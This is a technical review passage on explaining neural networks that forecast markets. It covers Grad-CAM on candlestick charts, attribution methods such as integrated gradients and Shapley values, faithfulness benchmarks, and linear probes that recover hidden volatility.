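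Another test removed the volume bars without retraining. The Sharpe ratio of the convolutional network's strategy fell by 14%, from 4.46 to 3.86, while the retrained transformer's fell by 22%. So the convolutional network uses volume, even though its sensitivity map gives the bars little weight. Such a map measures the effect of small changes, which can understate the effect of removing an input.

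These tests and the averages of Dixon and Zeng support each other. The tests show which parts of a chart this type of network is sensitive to, and the averages suggest what it detects there. The most direct check would be to change only the last closing price, redraw the chart, and measure how much the prediction changes.

### Heat maps as trading weights

Zhu and Zhu (2024), in *Enhancement of Price Trend Trading Strategies via Image-Induced Importance Weights*, tested their heat maps by trading on them. They trained a ResNet, a deeper convolutional network, on charts of the 1,800 largest Chinese stocks. For each chart, they computed one map for "up" and one for "down" with a smoothed version of Grad-CAM, which averages maps from several slightly noisy copies of the image. They then averaged each column of the map that matched the network's prediction to get a weight for each day.

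They then applied these weights to existing trading signals, so that a signal counted for more on days the map marked as important. With the best network, the Sharpe ratios of one-day strategies based on momentum and reversal rose by at least 219%. Across 7,846 trading rules, the average Sharpe ratio for one-day strategies rose from −0.10 to 0.25. Weights from a simpler convolutional network raised it only to −0.06. For week-long holding periods, the weights gave no notable advantage on the main signals.

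This is good evidence that the maps contain useful information about which days matter for returns. It is weaker evidence that they are faithful to the network, because an unfaithful map could still produce useful weights. If the maps give most weight to recent days, fixed weights that rise towards the last day might do as well without any network. The simpler network's poor result suggests that the details of the map matter, but comparing the maps with fixed weights would test this more directly.

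### Heat maps judged by eye

Zhang, Zhao and Lin studied three exchange-traded funds (funds bought and sold like shares) that follow stock indices in the United States, Hong Kong and mainland China. The network received 20-day charts and predicted whether the fund would rise the next day. They applied Grad-CAM to charts the network had classified correctly and compared the results with well-known patterns, such as the head and shoulders, a high peak between two lower ones.

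Most of the highlighted regions were in the right half of the chart. On head-and-shoulders charts they lay mainly around the turning points, on "broadening" charts along the upper and lower edges, and on "triangle" charts across almost the whole trend. Zhang, Zhao and Lin conclude that the network had learned classical technical patterns. But they counted a different kind of highlighting as a match for each pattern, so it is hard to think of a map that would have contradicted the conclusion. They also chose examples only from correct predictions.

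The patterns are very common under the study's definitions. In the test data for the US fund, 718 of 1,463 charts contained a head and shoulders and 707 contained an inverted one. Accuracy was 57.3% on all charts, 57.0% on those with a head and shoulders and 57.6% on those with an inverted one. Across all six patterns and three funds, accuracy on charts with a pattern stayed within about two percentage points of the overall figure. Some of these groups are small, and with 84 charts the standard error is about 0.5/√84, or 5.5 percentage points, so the differences don't show whether the network used the patterns. The US network was only about one point more accurate than a forecast that the fund would rise every day, which was right 56.2% of the time.

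Duong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Market Strength Prediction with CNNs on Candlestick Chart Images*, added pictures of named candlestick patterns to the charts they gave a network, and predicted whether the coming trend would be strong or weak. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 79.2% for Bitcoin, but fell from 75.3% to 62.3% for the euro-dollar exchange rate and from 70.1% to 65.3% for Apple shares. The network may have already extracted the patterns from the charts, or the patterns may contain little information, as one would expect if traders have already exploited them. Either way, the results do not support the idea that these networks depend on named patterns.

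*Visual Chart Representations for Cryptocurrency Regime Prediction* (Haggett, 2025) makes the claim about recent candles most explicitly. (Each candle shows one day's prices.) The network used 30 days of Bitcoin prices to predict whether the price would rise by more than 2% over the next week. Haggett reports that Grad-CAM maps for several test charts consistently highlighted the most recent candles, along with unusually large ones and places where the colour changed. Because traders read charts in a similar way, he takes this as reassurance that the network had not learned spurious correlations.

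That is an argument from plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against. The study doesn't compare the maps with those of a network with random weights or measure the effect of hiding the recent candles. The network also may not have learned much. Haggett had 500 charts per asset and used 75 of them for the final test. His main measure, the AUC, is the probability that the network ranks a random chart that preceded a rise above a random chart that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The best version scored 0.892 on Bitcoin, but adding a moving average to a price-only chart lowered the score from 0.815 to 0.362, and adding volume as well raised it to 0.703. Swings this large suggest that chance played a big part. On Ethereum and the S&P 500, the scores were 0.492 and 0.459.

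Another of Haggett's findings, that his network did best on charts showing only prices, has better support. Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?*, made a similar comparison with about 3.36 million windows of Chinese stock data and found that adding technical indicators to the price charts did not systematically improve returns. The indicators are calculated from prices, so a network may compute something similar internally or not need them. A heat map can't distinguish these possibilities, because the network would use the same pixels in both cases.

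### From regions to features

To find out what their retrained transformer represents, Chen, Liu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the transformer, which describes each chart with 384 numbers. They ranked the features by how much they contributed to predicting returns and inspected real charts that strongly activated each of the top 100. Only 30 of these features had charts that consistently shared a visible pattern. The researchers sorted the 30 into 11 groups with names such as "Isolated Upward Spike" and "Late Breakdown".

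They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with 11 patterns from the finance literature, including upward momentum and breakouts. They collected 50 real charts of each pattern, looked for features that responded to them, and found one for every pattern.

Changing a feature can show whether the forecast depends on it, a test that a heat map doesn't allow. The researchers shifted the transformer's description of each current chart away from a feature, so that the description matched different historical charts. The strongest shift lowered the strategy's Sharpe ratio from 6.37 to an average of 3.45 for four features selected for their link to returns, and to an average of 4.72 for the 11 textbook patterns. The network represents patterns that traders have names for, but its forecasts seem to depend more on other patterns. A comparison with shifts of the same size in random directions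 would show how much of the drop comes from the features themselves.

The feature names are less certain than the effects because the names rest only on people's judgement of the charts that activate a feature strongly. Charts make the names easier to test than most market data would, because anyone can draw a chart. A researcher could draw a flat price path with a single spike, vary the spike's height and date, and check whether the feature named "Isolated Upward Spike" responds as expected.

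## Attribution scores across time steps and inputs

Attribution methods give every number in an input a score for how much it contributed to one output. A network that receives 60 days of open, high, low and close prices and volume has 300 scores per forecast. The scores can separate Tuesday's closing price from Tuesday's volume, which is finer detail than the regions Grad-CAM marks in a picture. Researchers also call the scores saliency, and a grid of them a saliency map.

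### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest score is the gradient. If f(x) is the network's output and xᵢₜ is the value of input i at time t, the score is:

∂f / ∂xᵢₜ

The gradient for an input value at a given time step is the rate at which the output would change if that value rose slightly. It is exact for small changes, but it can miss the reason for a prediction. Suppose a model forecasts a rebound whenever yesterday's return was below −2%. After a return of −5%, a slightly larger or smaller loss would not change the forecast, so the gradient is zero even though the loss is the only reason for the forecast.

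*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposed integrated gradients, which follow the output over a larger change. The method starts from a reference input x′ that should contain no information, often all zeros. It then moves to the real input in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real input. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, 2 and 3, and the reference is zero for both. The gradient for the first input equals the second input, which rises from 0 to 3 as α goes from 0 to 1 and averages 1.5. The first input's score is therefore 2 × 1.5 = 3, and the second's is 3 × 1 = 3. The two scores add up to the model's output of 6. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

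### One forecast, two explanations

Attribution scores depend on how the input represents the prices. For example, a model that outputs the last price minus the first gives 5 for the prices 100, 101, 103, 102 and 105. The model could receive the five prices directly, or it could receive the first price and the four daily changes and add up the changes. Both versions give the same output for every possible price series.

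| Form of the input | Integrated gradients from zero | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Five prices | −100, 0, 0, 0, +105 | 5 |
| First price, then four daily changes | 0, +1, +2, −1, +3 | 5 |

Both rows use the same reference, a series in which every price is zero. Both sets of scores describe the model correctly, but the first suggests that nothing between the first and last days mattered, while the second spreads the forecast over all four changes and gives one of them a negative score.

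A flat line at 100 would be a more sensible reference for prices. The five prices then get the scores 0, 0, 0, 0 and +5, and the whole forecast seems to come from the last day. An analyst might conclude that the model reacts only to the latest price, although a one-point rise on the first day would change the output as much as a one-point rise on the last.

Completeness doesn't show which row is better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some researchers measure faithfulness by completeness, and that methods designed to satisfy completeness pass this test trivially.

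Returns have a more natural reference, since a return of zero means the price did not move. But a network trained on a volatile stock may never have received 60 zero returns in a row, so its output for that input could be arbitrary.

### Removing inputs

Occlusion replaces one input, or a group of them, with a reference value and measures how much the output changes:

Oᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ at its reference value)

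Occlusion needs no gradients, but it fails when two inputs carry the same information. Suppose a model outputs 1 if more shares are waiting on the buying side or if the last trade was a purchase, and 0 otherwise. When both are true, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of zero.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by testing each input in combination with every possible set of the others:

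φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, C is any set of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(C) is the output when only the inputs in C keep their real values. The weights make φᵢ the average effect of adding input i over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. In the example, the first input added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second doesn't change it, so each input gets a score of 0.5.

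In *Deep Learning*, a talk at a finance conference, Brigo (2019) pointed out that when inputs are correlated, replacing some of them with averages can produce combinations that hardly ever occur. In a daily price record, for example, replacing Tuesday's low with the average low could put it above Tuesday's high. The network's response to this impossible day would then become part of the score.

The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because forty inputs have 2⁴⁰ possible subsets, more than a trillion. Programs therefore sample some of the subsets or use an approximation. The common approximation for neural networks, Deep SHAP, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. It repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the results.

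### A benchmark with known answers

These methods all run on sequence networks, but checking their scores is harder because nobody knows in advance which inputs a trained network uses. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, therefore built 70 synthetic datasets in which they chose where to put the useful information.

Each example was a grid of 50 inputs by 50 time steps, filled with one of seven kinds of random series. In most datasets, the researchers added 1 to a block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The block's size and position varied across ten layouts, and in some layouts its position also changed from one example to the next. The researchers trained an LSTM, an LSTM with attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network, which slides its filters along the time axis. They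 applied ten attribution methods to networks that were more than 95% accurate and compared the results with random rankings.

The methods generally found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly all the inputs within them, including those that contained only noise. On market data, such a map might identify the right day without showing whether the price or the volume mattered. For the LSTM, which gave the worst results, masking the highest-ranked inputs did not clearly affect accuracy more than masking inputs at random. The choice of network affected the quality of the maps more than the choice of method did.

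Removal tests were also a poor guide, since the methods whose top-ranked inputs caused the steepest fall in accuracy were usually the worst at locating the informative cells. Unfamiliar inputs can't explain this, because the researchers replaced the removed values with new ones from the original distribution. A network may not need every informative cell, so a map that misses some could still be faithful. This makes the benchmark's recall scores harder to interpret than its finding that methods highlighted pure noise.

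In another experiment, Ismail and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on the same series, treating each one as an image with time along one axis and the inputs along the other. Its gradient maps highlighted the informative inputs within the informative time steps, while those from the temporal convolutional network mainly highlighted whole time steps. They also converted images of handwritten digits into time series. The temporal network's maps were readable when a digit was one series of 784 values, but not when it was 28 parallel series of 28 values. They conclude that attribution breaks down when a network has to handle both time and several inputs, but do not explain the mathematical reason.

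They warn against reading this as advice to treat time series as images, because doing so often makes the model less accurate and its input larger. The informative cells in their data also formed solid rectangles, which suit image filters better than an order book's columns do. This result can't be used to predict how DeepLOB's attribution maps would look, because that network passes the output of its convolutional layers to an LSTM.

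Ismail and colleagues also proposed a partial remedy, called temporal saliency rescaling, which scores time steps and inputs separately. It works with any attribution method R. The program blanks out time step t, recalculates the map and adds up how much all the scores changed:

Δₜ = Σ | R(X) − R(X without time step t) |

If Δₜ is above a chosen threshold, the program does the same for each input i at that time step:

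Δᵢ = Σ | R(X) − R(X without input i at time t) |

The final score is Δᵢ × Δₜ, or zero for time steps where Δₜ is below the threshold. Suppose Δₜ is 4 for Tuesday, and blanking out Tuesday's volume changes the map by 3, while blanking out its opening price changes the map by 0.5. The volume then scores 12 and the opening price scores 2.

Rescaling raised a combined measure of precision and recall for the temporal convolutional network's gradient maps from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block stayed in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. It did not help SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Rescaling also takes far more computation. A DeepLOB window of 100 snapshots and 40 columns would need 100 extra maps for the time steps, plus 40 for each time step that passed the threshold, or 400 if a tenth of them did.

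### Why early inputs fade in recurrent networks

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already found one reason for the LSTM's poor maps. An early input can affect the output only through the chain of hidden states that follows it. If hₜ is the state at time t and T is the last step, the gradient is a product with one factor for every step in between:

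∂f/∂xₜ = ∂f/∂h_T × (∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁ × … × ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) × ∂hₜ/∂xₜ

Over long gaps, the factor that each time step contributes to the gradient is roughly the LSTM's forget gate value multiplied by other numbers between 0 and 1. If every factor is 0.9, an input 50 steps before the end keeps only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its gradient.

The researchers tested this on series of 100 steps. With the informative block in the middle, the LSTM classified 98.6% of examples correctly, so it clearly used the block, yet the overlap between its saliency map and the block was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the block near the start, accuracy was only 53.4%, so an empty map there could simply mean that the network had learned almost nothing.

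To solve this, they changed the LSTM so that each step receives a learned mixture of the current and earlier inputs, which gives early inputs a shorter path to the output. The overlap for the middle block rose to 0.124, and accuracy reached 100%. This change could help someone designing a new model, but it doesn't explain an LSTM that a firm already uses.

A gradient map that highlights the last few days is weak evidence that an LSTM relies on them, because the map might look similar even if the network also used older data. A better test would be to insert the same price movement early in the window in one run and late in another, then compare how much the forecast changes.

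### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues introduced two sanity checks for attribution on images in 2018. The first is the random-weight test that Guided Backpropagation failed. For the second, they retrained the network on randomly shuffled labels. The attribution map should change in this test too, because the network has no real relation between images and labels to learn.

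Integrated gradients also had problems. Adebayo and colleagues showed mathematically that the method can turn into an edge detector on a very simple convolutional network, as Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) recount in *Time series saliency maps*.

One likely cause is that integrated gradients multiply by the input. Suppose three daily returns are +0.2%, −5% and +0.3%, and a linear model gives them the weights 0.6, −0.4 and 0.5. From a reference of zero, the scores in percentage points are 0.12, 2.00 and 0.15. With the random weights −0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, they are −0.06, −2.50 and 0.21. Each set of scores is correct for its own model, but the second day has the largest score in both because its return is so large, whatever the model has learned. Comparing the map with one from a random network is especially important for real returns, where a few days have much larger moves than the others.

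Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, applied both checks to time series in a comparison of 12 attribution methods. They used a one-dimensional version of AlexNet and six datasets, none of them financial. They also started from a series of zeros, added values in order of importance and counted how many the network needed before 90% of its predictions matched the originals. No method was best on every measure.

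| Method | Heart recordings | FordA, a manufacturing dataset | FaceDetection, with 144 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 11% of values | 70% | 63% |
| Feature ablation, a form of occlusion | 6% | 44% | 25% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 13% | 33% | 2% |

Guided Backpropagation gave the best result on two of these datasets, even though it failed on images. A good score on one faithfulness test is therefore not enough to trust a method.

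### Newer methods and tests

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) argues that a common removal test made integrated gradients look worse than they are. Suppose removing point A lowers a predicted probability by 0.3, and then removing point B raises it by 0.3. Removing both at once leaves the probability unchanged. Removing two minor points that each lower it by 0.05 changes it by 0.1, so the minor points look more important than A and B. Jang and colleagues instead remove the points one at a time and add up the size of every change, which gives A and B a total of 0.6 and the minor points 0.1.

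Integrated gradients scored 0.342 on this measure for predictions of hospital deaths, while the best recent method designed for time series scored 0.204. The same problem could easily affect tests on market models, since a forecast may combine many small influences, some raising it and others lowering it.

Jang and colleagues' own method, TIMING, keeps randomly chosen stretches of the series at their real values while moving the rest from zero to their real values, so the intermediate inputs are more realistic than a uniformly shrunken series. It scored 0.366 on the hospital data and 1.578 on industrial boiler data, where integrated gradients scored 0.752. However, unlike with integrated gradients, the attribution scores don't add up to the change in output. Jang and colleagues also question benchmarks with planted signals, because a network doesn't have to use the points where researchers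 put the information.

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) compared five methods on four datasets and found that removing inputs can affect some classes much more than others. An order-book model that predicts "up", "down" or "stationary" might have this problem, because a window of zero returns resembles a stationary market. Removing inputs could then quickly change "up" predictions but leave "stationary" ones the same, even if the attribution scores were equally good for both.

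*GRAIL* (2026) removes whole regions of a series, fills the gaps with realistic values from a generative model, and calculates Shapley-type scores for the regions. The correlation between these scores and the network's response to removal ranged from 0.657 to 0.921 on six groups of datasets, higher than for any of 12 other methods. The test used the same kind of realistic replacement as GRAIL, which gives GRAIL an advantage over methods designed for other kinds of removal. To use GRAIL on an order book, researchers would first need a good generative model of order books.

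The evidence outside classification is mixed. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution* (2026) found integrated gradients among the most reliably faithful methods on models that recommend videos and films from a user's history. Scores based on a transformer's attention were inconsistent, and on one dataset they tended to rank the inputs backwards. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested attribution on 30 sales series. Hiding values in order of attributed importance worsened the forecasts much faster than hiding them at random, but the spread of this advantage across series was about as large as its average, so the average gives limited assurance about any single forecast.

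*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that a list of separate scores for each input can't faithfully describe a time-series model as a whole, because it leaves out how the inputs depend on each other over time. For example, even perfect scores for Monday's volume and Tuesday's return don't show whether the model uses the return only when the earlier volume was high.

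### Scoring frequencies and trends

The price example showed that changing the form of the input changes the scores. Kechris and colleagues use this deliberately. They rewrite a series x as z = T(x), where T is a reversible transformation, and calculate integrated gradients for the parts of z. When these parts are ordinary numbers, the formula is:

IGᵢ = (zᵢ − z′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(T⁻¹(z′ + α(z − z′))) / ∂zᵢ dα

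The network still receives the original series, because T⁻¹ turns z back into x. Frequencies need complex numbers, so the researchers derive an extended version that preserves completeness.

The first test used a small hand-built network with two filters, one that let slow waves through and one that let fast waves through. The ordinary saliency map highlighted time points at regular intervals, which revealed little about how the network worked. The frequency map highlighted only the wave that the relevant filter detected, at 1 or 4 cycles per second.

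The next test used a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Removing the highest-scoring 3% of frequency components changed the estimate by an average of 66.4 beats per minute, compared with 10.1 for the highest-scoring 3% of time points. The comparison is somewhat uneven because each frequency component covers the entire recording, and a few can contain most of the signal. But the frequency map showed when the estimate came from the wearer's movements instead of the heartbeat, which someone could then check.

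Kechris and colleagues also separated trend from seasonal pattern to study TimesFM, a large pretrained forecasting model. On an artificial series, most of the model's long-horizon error came from underestimating the trend by 21%, while its error on the seasonal part was about 5%.

Kechris and colleagues mention finance only as a possible use. Returns have no regular rhythm like a heartbeat, so frequencies may not be the right components to score. Trends, daily changes or order-flow imbalance might work better, provided the transformation is reversible. Kechris and colleagues caution that a poor choice of components produces clean-looking maps that can mislead. The right choice is harder to recognize in market data than in a heart recording.

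*Explainable Prediction of Economic Time Series Using IMFs and Neural Networks* (2025) splits Apple's share price into eight components, ordered from the fastest fluctuations to the slowest, and trains an LSTM on them. Deep SHAP assigned 48.4% of the total contribution to the slowest component and 25.8% to the next slowest. One would expect this from almost any accurate model of price levels, because tomorrow's price is usually close to today's. The scores therefore give little information about whether the network can predict a change.

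### A pricing model with a known answer

Brigo, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability in deep learning for finance*, tested attribution on a financial problem that experts already understand. They used the Heston model, which describes an asset's price S together with its variance v, the square of its volatility:

dS = √v · S · dW₁

dv = κ(θ − v) dt + σ√v · dW₂

W₁ and W₂ are random fluctuations with correlation ρ. The variance starts at v₀ and tends to return to its long-term level θ at speed κ, while σ controls how much it fluctuates. These five parameters determine the prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell the asset on a future date at a fixed price called the strike.

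The researchers trained networks to infer the parameters of the Heston model from option prices. All 10,000 examples came from that model. Each input was a grid of 88 volatilities implied by the option prices, for eight expiry dates and 11 strikes. The grid is not a time series, so the study tests attribution in finance but not across time.

Finance theory suggests that the starting variance v₀ should depend mainly on options that expire soon and have strikes near the current price, and that ρ and σ should depend mainly on strikes far from it. The Shapley values matched these expectations for a fully connected network, but for a convolutional network they gave weight to later expiry dates for v₀ and to strikes near the current price for σ. The LIME scores followed no clear pattern, and repeated runs could give different results. DeepLIFT (the method behind Deep SHAP) and the related layer-wise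 relevance propagation also differed from Shapley values on which options were most important.

Brigo and colleagues conclude that Shapley values work best, but their comparison favoured Shapley values. It applied them to each parameter separately, while the heat maps from the other methods combined all five parameters. A combined map can't show whether a method finds the right options for v₀. The researchers leave separate maps for future work.

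Expert intuition is also a test of plausibility, because experts know how options relate to the parameters but not what each network calculates. The convolutional network's average error on v₀ was 6.47%, compared with 1.07% for the other network, so its odd scores may accurately describe a worse model. If so, attribution usefully revealed the flaw, but confirming this would require changing the suspect inputs and observing how the network responds.

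### Attribution on real trades

Brigo and colleagues suggested real market data as the next step. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026), Naviglio and Lillo studied trades in ten Nasdaq stocks from June 2024, leaving out the most extreme values and the first and last half hour of each day. They trained a network on the first half of the data and tested it on the second. The network predicted the next return and signed volume from those of the previous 20 trades. Signed volume is positive for a purchase and negative for a sale.

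The network predicted returns better than a linear model for nine of the ten stocks. For Apple, it explained 9.5% of the variation in returns on later data, compared with 6.4% for the linear model. The signal was weak by the standards of image recognition but much stronger than in most daily returns.

Deep SHAP gave by far the largest scores to the most recent trade. Vanishing saliency can't explain this, because a fully connected network receives all 20 trades at once and has no chain of states. A recent purchase raised both the predicted return and the predicted volume, though the effect levelled off for larger trades. A recent price rise lowered the predicted return. The two inputs also interacted. If the last trade had not moved the price, the network predicted a move in the same direction as that trade. A price change weakened or reversed that prediction.

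Naviglio and Lillo found similar patterns when they averaged the real data directly, so the patterns were not artifacts of Deep SHAP. They then wrote the patterns as a short nonlinear formula and fitted it to the data. The formula predicted better than the linear model and about as well as the network. Like rebuilding curve detectors by hand, this tests the description, since a wrong one would probably have performed worse.

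The result is strong evidence that attribution can lead to a testable description of market behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the scores were faithful to this network, because two models can be equally accurate but make different errors. Comparing the formula's forecasts with the network's for each trade would show how much of the network's behaviour the formula captures.

Both halves of the data also came from a single month. According to *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026), some early Shapley studies of stock returns calculated scores for a whole sample or for a few fixed dates. It cites later work on property funds in which the most important variables changed between the 2008 financial crisis, the years of low interest rates and the pandemic. *NVExplain* (2026), a preliminary study of general forecasting models,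 reports that its full method became less faithful on an exchange-rate dataset, which it attributes to the simplified model used in place of the network.

None of these studies measured how well attribution finds a known signal as weak as those in daily returns. Ismail and colleagues used networks that were more than 95% accurate, whereas a model of daily returns may be right only slightly more than half the time. Attribution will still produce a complete set of scores for every forecast, even if the model has learned only noise.

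Planting a signal in real data would test this directly. Researchers could shuffle the order of real daily returns to remove most existing patterns, then make each day's return depend slightly on the return three days earlier. They could start with a correlation of 0.5, lower it in stages to 0.05, and train a network at each stage. A good method should give the highest scores to the third day back for as long as the network uses it. To check whether the network uses that day, researchers could change its return and measure the effect on the forecast.

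## Linear probes for hidden volatility

Researchers use linear probes to test whether a network has computed something that no single input contains, such as the market's current volatility. Attribution scores don't show this. A linear probe is a small linear model that researchers train to estimate one chosen quantity from a network's activations.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, developed the method on image classifiers. They compare probes to thermometers, because a probe takes a measurement without changing the network. The researcher freezes the network, runs many inputs through it and records the activations z₁, z₂ and so on in one layer. To read a quantity h, the probe computes:

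ĥ = c + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

Regression finds the constant c and the weights b that make the squared errors smallest. Many studies use ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights and so limits how much noise the probe can fit. The researcher then scores the probe on new inputs:

R² = 1 − Σ(h − ĥ)² / Σ(h − h̄)²

Here h̄ is the average of h. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts h̄ scores 0. If the true values are −2, −1 and 0 and the probe predicts −1.8, −1.1 and −0.1, the squared errors add up to 0.06. The squared distances of the true values from their average add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 0.06/2 = 0.97.

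In ResNet-50, an image classifier, linear probes after the first block of layers misclassified 94% of photographs, compared with 31% after the last block. The later layers rearranged information that was already in the pixels so that a weighted sum could pick it out. A probe measures how well a weighted sum can do this.

Some of this rearranging happens without training. Alain and Bengio also probed a handwritten-digit classifier before training it, and its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A high score therefore means little until the researcher compares it with the score of the same probe fitted to a copy of the network with random weights.

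In *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, Acero (2026) made this comparison for transformers trained on simulated order messages. He set up the simulated markets himself, so he knew the true value of every quantity he probed for. He also fitted the same kind of regression to 22 summary statistics of the messages, without a network.

| Quantity | R², trained network | R², untrained network | R², summary statistics |
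|---|---|---|---|
| Share of momentum traders | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| How fast one event stops triggering others | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Rate of messages | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| How far orders lie from the best price | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The evidence that the network learned something comes from the first two quantities, where training made a large difference. The last two have the highest scores but provide almost no evidence of learning.

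### Readable but not used

A flexible probe can also learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this on a language model in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorizing. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A multilayer perceptron scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could learn almost any labelling, and its high accuracy was little evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity.

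The same problem occurs with time series. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), a perceptron probe reached its best score at the network's input layer, before the later layers had processed the data.

In the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to design such control tasks for anything larger than a word. Returns don't repeat as words do, so researchers working with market data need a different control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position in a text. A researcher with a model of many stocks could similarly shuffle the volatility values among windows of the same stock. Some stocks are always more volatile than others, so a probe that only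 recognized the stock would score just as well after the shuffle.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. Suppose a network's last layer has one unit for momentum m and one for volatility v, and its forecast is f = m. A probe can recover v perfectly, although v has no effect on the forecast.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that a probe can detect a property that a network did not need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help. Yet for one of the networks, a probe identified the tense of other sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks started with.

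To find out whether a network uses a quantity, a researcher can remove the probe's direction from the activations:

z′ = z − (z · b) b

Here b is the list of probe weights, scaled to length 1, and z · b is the sum of each activation times its weight. If z = (2, 1) and b = (0.6, 0.8), then z · b is 2 and z′ is (0.8, −0.6), for which the probe's output is 0. The rest of the network then runs on z′. If the forecast hardly changes, the network was probably not relying on that direction. Belinkov describes one study of language models in which removing easily readable properties did not necessarily hurt performance much, and another in which adjusting activations with a probe improved the model's grammar. Whether a network relies on a readable property seems to depend on the property and the model, so each case has to be tested separately.

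### Volatility as a hidden quantity

Volatility is a good target for a probe because finance has a precise mathematical model of it. In a stochastic volatility model, the return at time t is:

rₜ = exp(hₜ/2) × εₜ

Here εₜ is a random draw with mean 0 and variance 1, and hₜ, called the log-volatility, is the logarithm of the variance of returns and changes over time. When hₜ is −1, returns have a variance of e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and a standard deviation of about 0.61. The following returns all come from days with the same volatility.

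| Random draw | Return | Squared return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| −1.5 | −0.91 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The squared return equals the variance on average, but a single squared return is a very poor estimate of it. The standard deviation of a squared return is 0.37 × √2, or about 0.52, which is larger than the variance itself. Someone who saw only the second day would estimate more than twice the true variance. Averaging 21 squared returns reduces the standard deviation to 0.52/√21, or about 0.11, which is still 31% of the true variance. To forecast well, a model has to infer h from many noisy returns while h keeps changing.

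Nobody can observe h in real markets, even afterwards, or score a probe against it. *FinStressTS* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for testing forecasting models on artificial data, because real prices mix several mechanisms that researchers can't separate.

### Recovering the hidden state

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, simulated six assets whose log-volatilities follow:

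hₜ₊₁ = −1 + A(hₜ + 1) + ηₜ

hₜ is a list of six values, one per asset, and ηₜ is a list of small random shocks. The matrix A lets the assets influence each other's volatility, which then rises and falls in cycles. Huang and Wang ran separate simulations with cycles of 21 to 730 steps. They cut each simulation into 6,000 windows and trained small networks to predict each asset's next squared return from its past 21 returns, without access to h.

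The transformer had one layer and one attention head. It used a linear layer to turn each asset's 21 returns into a vector of 64 numbers, scaled that vector to unit length and added a learned vector that identified the asset. An attention step then mixed information between assets, and a feed-forward step processed each asset further. The output layer took a weighted sum of the final activations and applied an exponential to keep the forecast positive. For comparison, a multilayer perceptron with three layers of 64 units processed each asset separately.

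Huang and Wang trained both networks with two losses. One was the squared error between the forecast v and the squared return r², and the other was a likelihood loss, log v + r²/v, which is smallest on average when v equals the true variance. The average likelihood loss rises above this minimum by 0.19 when the forecast is twice the true variance and by 0.31 when it is half.

For a 365-step cycle, a ridge probe was fitted to the final activations and compared with the network's output layer. If the output layer works well, its weighted sum should equal h. The table gives the median R² over ten training runs.

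| Network | Training loss | Probe | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Likelihood | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Transformer | Squared error | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Likelihood | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Squared error | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Both networks contained most of the information about the next volatility in a form that could be extracted with a weighted sum, but their output layers did not make full use of it after training with squared error. This may be because large squared returns have a big influence on that loss.

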